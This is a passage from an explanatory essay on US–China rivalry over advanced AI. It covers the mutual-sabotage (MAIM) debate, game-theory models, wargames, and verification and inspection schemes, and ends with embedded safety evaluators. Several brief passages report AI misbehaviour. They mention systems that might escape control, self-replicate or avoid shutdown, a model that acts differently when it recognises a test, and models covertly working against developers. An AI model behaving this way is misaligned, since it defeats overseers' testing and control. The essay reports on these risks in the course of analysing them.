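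Chinese leaders do not seem to expect a sudden defeat. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but does not dominate AI research in China as it does in Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues likewise wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. But Chinese leaders could quickly change their minds if they saw American models improving much faster than their own.

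Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman think so large a project probably could not be kept secret. If rivals think they can win, the race must be close, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take the fewest precautions when the race is close and they know each other's capabilities. A close race could therefore make an attack less likely but an accident more likely.

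### The case for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). The name echoes *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage its project. They might secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre.

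MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will threaten one another's AI projects and that governments should make these threats clearer and more predictable.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction down into three claims:

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
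2. China would therefore sabotage American AI projects.
3. The United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

The countries' roles could be reversed, or Russia could take China's place. Delaney notes that Russia might have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

### Whether one country could get far enough ahead

The main argument for the first claim is about recursive self-improvement. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state whose AI systems did all its AI research could leave its rivals far behind. That state might then invent "superweapons" faster than anyone else could respond, and perhaps overcome nuclear deterrence.

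In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country would get so far ahead in AI. In 2025 they thought China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models if it wanted to. They also expect nuclear powers to be able to protect their weapons from an AI-assisted attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short delay could matter much more once AI did the research. If research became ten times faster, a country six months ahead could make as much progress as used to take five years before its rival reached the same starting point. They add that no government can base its security on the hope that the AI companies are wrong about this.

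In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and unevenly across fields. A brilliant AI might design a drug or a weapon in a day, but people would still have to test and manufacture it. CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would have to turn it into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost.

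Nobody can yet settle this disagreement, because no country has fully automated AI research. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. Many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might recognize a real threat too late. It might also attack over a threat that did not exist.

### Whether a rival would sabotage the leader

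Delaney considers possible Chinese attacks ranging from cyberattacks and cut cables to assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics. He thinks China would be less likely to use harsher methods. He counts the second claim as true only if the attacks delayed American AI development by at least six months.

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are easy targets because these projects depend on companies with weak security, a fragile supply chain for chips and huge data centres that give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) are more sceptical in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr explains that they think neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

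The two sides may have different kinds of attack in mind. A spy could corrupt a training run without destroying hundreds of buildings, but this might delay the project by only a few weeks. An attack that stopped American AI development for years would probably have to be much larger and would look like the start of a war.

Sabotage may also become harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and training spread across many sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. Better surveillance could also expose saboteurs. A government that expected these changes would have to decide whether to attack before they happened.

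Wildeford and Delaney object that threats against AI projects lack the features that make nuclear deterrence work.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Whether it applies to AI projects |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger | No, because AI improves gradually |
| The target can see the attack coming | No, because developers could hide projects, and rivals could misjudge them |
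| The target knows who attacked | No, because AI could help attackers disguise themselves |
| The target can still retaliate | Unclear |
| Retaliation would almost certainly succeed | Unclear, because developers could rebuild or train elsewhere |
| The weapons do not act by themselves | Unclear, because AI could escape control |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state would sabotage a dangerous project before it was finished, so it would not need to survive a first strike, and the threat could deter the builder even if nobody could identify the saboteur.

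This deals with the objections about retaliation and attribution, but not with the lack of a clear trigger. It also makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power that can retaliate after an attack has time to find out whether a warning is false, but a state that relies on stopping a project before it is finished has to act while the evidence is still uncertain.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger, or red line, be fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems builds the next generation without human researchers. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, objects that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it lasting months to years. They also argue that a red line does not have to be exact.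 The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

But a power cut is easier to notice than a change in how a company does its research. Anthropic already tells investors that each version of Claude can help build the next. A Chinese intelligence officer would probably have to rely on stolen documents and the company's own claims to judge when that help had become full autonomy. If China then attacked, a dispute over whether a company had crossed a safety threshold would have become a serious conflict.

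There is also disagreement about whether governments would dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that countries now regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have seemed absurd in 1930. They also note that intelligence agencies and cyber forces need little encouragement to spy on a rival's technology or prepare attacks on it. Delaney gives the second claim a probability of about 60%, assuming the first is true.

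### Whether the leader would stop

Rehman and colleagues dispute the third claim. They argue that a country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

Suppose finishing the project would be worth 100 to the United States, stopping would be worth nothing, and Chinese sabotage would succeed 60% of the time. Continuing would then be worth 40, before counting any other damage. China's threat of sabotage would persuade the United States to stop only if the other damage from the attacks and the danger of war outweighed that 40, or if the United States got something in return for stopping. A Chinese promise to stop as well might be enough, if the United States could verify it.

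Hendrycks and Khoja think threats could be useful even against a determined builder. Protecting a project from sabotage takes money and time away from research. A rival could also aim its threats at the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, to encourage the builder to choose safer ones. They doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences if it expected strong resistance.

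American leaders might also refuse to back down because doing so would look weak, or because they thought China was bluffing. Delaney thinks they would probably want to avoid a major war, and puts the third claim, that the United States would back down, at about 60%. Multiplying his three estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would accurately describe events. The estimates also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would seriously disrupt American AI development and the United States would not back down.

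The three estimates are one analyst's judgements. If each were ten percentage points higher, the 25% would rise to 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would fall to 15%. Not every case in the 17% would be a war, since the sabotage could be limited to cyberattacks.

### Whether threats would make the race safer

Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive" and warn that they could make both sides constantly ready to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that pursuing total dominance is the aggressive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. In their view, critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They want states to discuss red lines, agree on how to rank responses by severity, and eventually verify each other's compliance. An early cyberattack could then serve as a warning and leave time to negotiate.

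A government frightened by a rival's AI might consider sabotage whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. But under MAIM, countries would also avoid protecting their AI projects so well that a rival could see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Keeping projects vulnerable makes threats to sabotage them more believable, but it also increases the advantage of striking first, which in the bargaining model leaves less room for a peaceful settlement.

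Whether it is worth risking war to slow another state's AI project depends partly on how likely people think loss of control is. Delaney points out that if a long pause is almost the only way to avoid it, even a dangerous way of forcing one may be worthwhile. If careful researchers could solve the problem without a pause, threatening war to slow them down would be much harder to justify. Disagreement about the probability of losing control therefore leads to disagreement about how much risk of war to accept. The answer also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and how much one would mind living in a world dominated by China or the United States.

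Wildeford and Delaney describe an opposite strategy, in which the United States would protect its data centres, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. The United States would keep its chance of winning the race, but its rivals would know less about what it was doing and have more reason to fear it.

### Restraint and resilience instead

Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that promises would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. He would combine them with better intelligence about foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. Developers would disperse, conceal and defend their data centres, and the rest of society would prepare for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escaped control.

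Mazarr argues that this is closer to the logic that kept the peace during the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other with a surprise attack, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being able to carry out such an attack on AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States be able to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, without having to win the race or slow it down.

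In the original example, an attack had a 60% chance of success and an expected gain of 12. If dispersing the data centres cut that chance to 30%, the expected gain would fall to 6, less than the attack's cost of 10. The worried state would then leave the project alone, even though it was just as frightened as before.

The transition to more resilient data centres could be dangerous, however. A state that knew its rival's data centres would be much harder to hit in two years would have a reason to strike sooner. The rival's efforts to protect them could also look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Resilience also makes it harder to stop a project that really is about to cause a disaster. It therefore reduces the risk of conflict but not the risk of an accident at the project itself.

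Mueller, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes three ways a state can discourage an attack. It can make the attack likely to fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or offer something that makes peace more attractive, such as shared technology. Threats of punishment work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Defenses that make an attack likely to fail still work, and so do rewards if the rival values them enough.

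### What exercises suggest about leaders' choices

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND scenario that tests how people might respond to a sudden AI crisis. Participants advised the US president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party was starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

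The participants' advice depended heavily on what they believed about AI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Participants who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

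In this exercise, fear of losing control tended to lead to negotiation, while fear of dominance tended to lead to confrontation. The first result is reassuring, but the participants were advising a country with its own leading AI company. A country with no AI project to slow down would have less to offer in a negotiation and might rely more on threats.

The participants also struggled to judge whether the scenario's technical claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a company had achieved AGI and whether being first would matter. Otherwise, a president might have to decide how to respond to China based on a company's request for money.

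Another exercise, Intelligence Rising, usually has four teams representing companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system. Company teams often told governments that safety was important but gave it a low priority internally. People take greater risks in a game than they would with real lives, so these results are better evidence of which paths to war seem natural than of how likely those paths are.

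### What the game theory shows

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simpler model, in which two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country gets AGI first. Finishing first is worth A, and finishing second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared dangers of haste. If only one accelerates, the careful country finishes first with probability x, which is less than a half.

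When the other country is careful, accelerating raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also brings a loss of c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the extra reward is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Shared danger | Both careful | One accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 60 each | 66 for the faster, 34 for the careful | 50 each |
| c = 30 | 60 each | 46 for the faster, 14 for the careful | 30 each |

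When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. So both accelerate and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had been careful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which acting on self-interest leaves both sides worse off than cooperating.

When c is 30, a country that expects its rival to be careful does best to be careful too. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should also accelerate, since 30 is better than 14. The two countries then have a coordination problem, which they could solve if each were confident that the other would be careful. Katzke and Futerman call a similar situation a *trust dilemma*, and argue that it follows from the assumptions people use to justify a race, because an AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army would also be extremely dangerous to the country that lost control of it.

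As with companies, a disagreement about the danger would prevent cooperation. If one country estimated the danger, c, at 10 and the other at 30, both would accelerate, and the more worried country would get a payoff of 30, by its own estimate, instead of 60.

The countries may also find it easier to cooperate while AGI seems far away. In another version of the model, they choose a fixed pace at the start and receive smaller benefits from AI in each round until AGI arrives. With c at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, both countries can settle on careful development if it brings each of them at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. With a 50% chance, it would have to bring at least 6 more. A government that wants an agreement therefore has reason to seek one early, before the prize of AGI outweighs the steady benefits of cooperation.

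Neither version allows one country to attack the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage and finds that it is usually the best choice for both sides. The prospect of decisive new weapons and preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable, while shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control can make cooperation possible. The sabotage finding supports the prediction that rivals will sabotage each other more than it supports the hope that the threat of sabotage will stop them from racing. Like the other models, this one assumes its payoffs, so it cannot show whether real governments have them.

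### How nuclear weapons change the decision

Nuclear weapons greatly increase what a state could lose by attacking. In the original example, the worried state expected to gain 12 and lose 10 by attacking. Suppose the attack also carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, which the state considered as bad as losing control of AI. This would raise the expected loss to 15 and make the attack a bad choice. The state would now attack only if it put the chance of an AI disaster above 25%.

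Katzke and Futerman think a state might still risk a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, believing that neither side would want a larger war. That belief could be wrong. Wildeford and Delaney cite the first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore hesitate to use even a method it considered mild.

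AI could also make nuclear weapons harder to control. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear launches, particularly in weaker states that were losing ground. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called "Dead Hand" to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. A state that feared a surprise attack on its command system might be tempted to automate more of the launch decision, which would leave less time to discover that a cyberattack on a data centre was not the start of a nuclear war.

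Countries without nuclear weapons or close protection from a nuclear ally are easier targets. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attack shows that states will strike data centres in wartime, though Iran was not trying to stop a dangerous AI project.

### Why Taiwan matters

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Hendrycks and colleagues consider American dependence on these chips a serious weakness. A Chinese blockade or invasion could slow American AI development without an attack on the United States. Katzke and Futerman list chip factories among the possible targets of a preemptive attack.

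A war over Taiwan would probably not be about AI alone, since China has other reasons to want the island and the United States has other reasons to defend it. But Chinese leaders who feared an American AI breakthrough might see less reason to wait, and American leaders might consider Taiwan more important to defend because of AI. The dispute is also territorial, and such disputes have historically been the most likely to lead to war.

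American chip controls may have reduced what China would lose by disrupting Taiwan's factories, because China is already cut off from many of the best chips. If the United States made more chips at home, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, a blockade of Taiwan would do less damage to American AI projects, but China might also conclude that the United States had less reason to fight for it.

A war over Taiwan would also remove some of the restraints on attacking AI projects. Delaney notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. The United States and China would already be suffering many of the consequences that discourage an attack in peacetime, and data centres that served their armed forces would be obvious targets. A war that began over something else could therefore lead to serious conflict over AI, even if neither government would have started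 a war over a safety dispute.

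## How inspection, shared testing and common rules reduce the danger

A government considering an attack on a rival's AI project has to guess what the project can do, how likely it is to go wrong and whether the rival would keep a promise to slow down. Institutions can replace some of this guesswork with evidence, using shared testing for disputes about facts and inspection for disputes about compliance. Governments still have to negotiate where to set a limit and who should set it, because these are political questions. Disputes over advantage usually end only with some compensation, as the beef dispute did.

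### Testing together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to narrow the widest factual disagreement about AI. Its paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes the attempt. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants formed two groups, the "concerned" and the sceptics. Everyone in the concerned group was a specialist in a relevant field, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

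The participants debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions to be answered by 2030 that would most change their minds. At the end, the concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither had moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

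A change that small could easily leave a government's decision unchanged. In the earlier example, attacking a rival's project was worthwhile if the chance of disaster was above about 17%. A government that lowered its estimate from 20% to 19% would still attack.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a large fall in population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such harm, which a test of today's models cannot settle.

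*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the study as an exploration of the method's limits. The study was small, and its participants had mostly arguments to exchange rather than new test results. Governments would probably be even harder to persuade because, unlike the participants, they could gain from slowing down a rival.

In later attempts, rivals have examined the same systems. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found worrying behaviour in two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, mainly that they would help with misuse. But it judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well at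 resisting attempts to get around their safeguards.

A competitor's praise for a company's model is better evidence than the company's own praise, and so is a competitor's discovery of a fault that the company's tests had missed. But the exercise covered only models already on sale, and each company's newest model came out too late to be included. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which the American and British governments also test the company's models. No comparable arrangement lets Chinese officials test American models or American officials test Chinese ones before release.

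### Why inspection can fail even when both sides want a deal

Arms races are wasteful, so rivals should prefer an agreement that leaves them equally strong for less money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rivals rarely reach one, a puzzle much like Fearon's. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help their government attack.

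A workable deal must let the inspecting state see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A offers state B better terms if B does not arm. B can cheat by secretly investing in weapons, which for present purposes could be a forbidden AI system. In each period the attempt succeeds with probability λ, and A then finds out. If it does not succeed, A still detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B keeps the deal if:

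[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × R ≥ λ × G − k

R is the reward B would lose if A discovered the attempt, G is how much more B would get from a successful attempt than after being punished, and k is the cost of trying. R cannot be larger than the total the deal saves the two sides, because otherwise A would be better off without the deal.

Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 5, k is 0.05 and the deal saves the two sides 1 in total. The temptation to cheat is then 0.1 × 5 − 0.05 = 0.45. If A relies on spies and satellites and τ is 0.2, B has only a 28% chance of losing its reward, so even giving B the whole saving of 1 would not deter it from cheating. If inspections raise τ to 0.5, that chance rises to 55%, and a reward of 0.82 is enough.

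A would keep the remaining 0.18. Suppose A could attack instead of keeping the deal, and its inspectors discover weaknesses that make an attack worth 0.3 more to it. A would then do better to break the deal and attack. B can foresee this, so it refuses the inspections, and A may take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman think Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War of 1991 because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it, not because it still had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, France refused to limit its forces without inspections, but Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses.

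The great powers were able to limit battleships by treaty in 1922 because spies could track such large ships without inspections. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, uses the treaty as a warning, since Japan later withdrew from it. Monitoring good enough to catch secret cheating still cannot stop a state from leaving openly, but it does give the others time to respond.

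Careful design can sometimes ease the trade-off. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but did not have to examine the production lines. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

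### Counting chips, inspecting data centres and testing models

The trade-off becomes harsher the closer inspectors get to an AI model itself.

| What inspectors check | What they could prove | What they might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | How much computing power a country has declared | Little beyond where the chips are |
| Use of a data centre | Whether declared chips are training a forbidden model | Security systems, hardware flaws and customers' work |
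| The model | What the model can do and how it behaves in tests | Military abilities, research secrets and the tester's own weaknesses |

Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could compare a country's declared chips with production and sales records. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has played down the difficulty of tracking chips, though he was apparently talking about exported American ones. PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* quotes him saying that server racks are eight feet tall, weigh two tons and "don't walk out doors". Smugglers can still divert chips before anyone installs them, and China increasingly makes its own. Inspectors also cannot tell from chip counts whether a company is running a chatbot for millions of customers or training a dangerous model.

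To check whether a developer is following common rules, inspectors would have to know what its chips are doing. In one proposed scheme, each chip would occasionally save a "fingerprint" of the model it was working on, a short code from which nobody could reconstruct the model. The developer would keep a record of its training. Inspectors would choose chips at random, and a computer that both sides trusted would check whether the recorded training produced the saved fingerprints.

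Inspectors could detect secret training without checking every chip. If a developer used 1% of the chips in a data centre of 100,000 for secret training, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of those used. But random checks work only in declared data centres. Intelligence agencies would still have to look for hidden ones, perhaps by their heat and electricity use, and the search will get harder if developers learn to train powerful models with fewer chips.

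Much of the technology for verifying AI agreements is unfinished. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) described methods for verifying chip use as early-stage and noted that the hardware would have to resist physical tampering. It also found mathematical proofs of safe behaviour inadequate for language models. A more recent overview for general readers, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), still takes its main ideas from academic papers. Rival governments have not used such methods to check an AI agreement, because they have no such agreement.

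Testing a rival's model would reveal the most about both sides. To measure whether a model can attack a power grid, testers need to know a lot about the weaknesses of power grids, and they would hardly want to share that knowledge with the model's owner. The owner would worry that the testers would learn what its model could do in a war. Bucknall and colleagues point to early evidence that testers can work in secure environments that keep their test data private. This would protect the testers' data, but the results may still reveal sensitive information about the model.

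AI inspections would also be less reliable than those in Coe and Vaynman's model, where inspectors may miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. Inspectors might mistake an unusual burst of ordinary work in a data centre for secret training. An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as OpenAI found with its Astra model.

### Whether anyone could check China's compliance

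Many American sceptics doubt that China would honour an agreement on AI. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes Sacks as saying in September 2026 that China is "very unlikely to join a global agreement". In May, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*, he had been open to talks on narrower matters. Sacks's objection was mainly about China's willingness, while the R Street Institute addresses verification more directly. It argues that a party to an AI treaty could appear to comply while carrying on in secret, because cheating would be hard to detect and would cost little.

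China already admits foreign inspectors to some sensitive sites. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of a proposed AI treaty, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites there alongside Chinese regulators. It accepts that Chinese regulators often lack independence, but argues that a treaty could rely on their technical competence instead. The precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear weapons state, chooses which sites to open to the IAEA and does not offer its weapons plants. Its leaders might also close their most advanced AI laboratories to inspectors.

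In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, agrees that perfect verification is impossible. But she thinks an agreement only has to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. For example, if a country would gain 30 by cheating and lose 100 if caught, a detection rate of just over 30% would deter it.

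That reasoning fails if the cheater could gain a decisive advantage and so escape punishment. Inspectors would then have to discover the cheating before it succeeded. A detection rate of 30% a year might deter a country whose secret project needed ten years, but not one whose project needed six months.

Sacks's doubt about China's willingness is harder to answer than the R Street Institute's doubt about detection, at least for training runs that need enormous data centres, because better monitoring cannot make a government sign an agreement. But the sceptics seldom mention that China would have the same doubts about the United States, where private companies do most of the AI development and the federal government relies on their cooperation. An agreement that China could trust would probably require Chinese or neutral inspectors at American data centres. Congress might find that as hard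 to accept as Beijing would find foreign inspectors at Chinese ones.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University quoted by ABC News, thinks a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but is also unnecessary at first. Trump and Xi could start by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, which would make it politically easier for their officials to work together.

### Where rivals could already work together

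During the Cold War, rivals cooperated on dangerous technology while they were preparing to fight each other. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the 1980s the two countries tested methods for measuring each other's nuclear explosions, which helped them agree on limits. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety.

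Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which joint work on AI safety could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, since some safety techniques also improve performance. It could help a rival catch up. It could reveal national secrets beyond AI, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks. A partner could also use it to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

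Bucknall and colleagues apply these concerns to four areas of research. They rate methods for verifying claims about AI systems favorably, because these can be limited to checking facts that both sides already know, such as how much computing power a training run used. The main danger is that one side builds in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find faults.

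Shared protocols also look promising because they would mostly formalize what experts already agree on. They could include a common definition of an AI incident, rules about which incidents to report, and standards for protecting models from theft. The planned incident channel between the United States and China still lacks a common definition of an incident.

Shared infrastructure is riskier. A jointly owned computing cluster could run safety experiments that neither side could afford alone, but a partner could also use it to build more powerful models. Joint evaluation is difficult because the techniques that reveal a model's full abilities can also improve it. For example, asking early language models to think step by step made them much better at many tasks. Tests for false or biased statements would be safer to share than tests of hacking ability.

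Bucknall and colleagues favour verification and protocols but do not advise against the other two areas. They also chose not to study the benefits of each kind of cooperation. The safest kinds may be the least useful for preventing a conflict. For example, a shared definition of an incident would help officials in a crisis, but China could not use it to find out whether an American model was dangerous, as it could with joint evaluation.

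### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies face a similar trade-off, but the secrets they risk revealing are commercial rather than military. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that outside evaluators should control their own findings. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

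On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had brought in six employees of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

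Other evaluators at Anthropic will have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in a lower tier whose members need permission to publish.

A month later OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than those METR has at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the OpenAI terms in detail.

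| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months. Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run in the first phase |
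| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks. Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons. The magazine is not neutral, because its publisher is suing OpenAI, but three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed made similar complaints. They regard the terms as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the kind of access employees have.

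More importantly, Thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The assessments can therefore help settle disputes about how OpenAI's models behave, but they are much less useful for disputes about compliance. They also would not show a competitor how fast OpenAI was advancing, and a pacing arrangement would require that information.

The September accord between the Trump administration and six companies does not commit the companies to audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* observes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt internal controls and audits, while they promise that they "will" meet regularly. The News' *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports that California has gone further by passing a law on audit standards,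 and that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to answer to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders.

Even an excellent evaluator of this kind would do little to reassure Beijing, because METR is an American organisation and Chinese officials could not see the evidence behind its redactions. Wagman likewise writes that embedded evaluators solve the problem within a laboratory but not between strategic rivals.

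### Who could set a common limit

Several organisations could, in theory, decide how much risk is acceptable. Those that include both the United States and China have little power, and those that would have the most far-reaching powers have only been proposed.

| Institution | Who takes part | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards bodies | National standards organisations, including American and Chinese ones, with company experts | Nothing by itself, though laws and contracts can make a standard binding |
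| International network of AI safety institutes | Government institutes from the United States, Britain, Japan, the EU and others, but not China | Nothing. Tests usually depend on companies' consent |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Independent experts on the panel, and all UN members in the dialogue | Nothing. The panel reports and the dialogue discusses |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | China and its partners, but no major Western democracy | Nothing against countries outside it |
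| Proposed ban on superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Limits on AI training, with force as a last resort |

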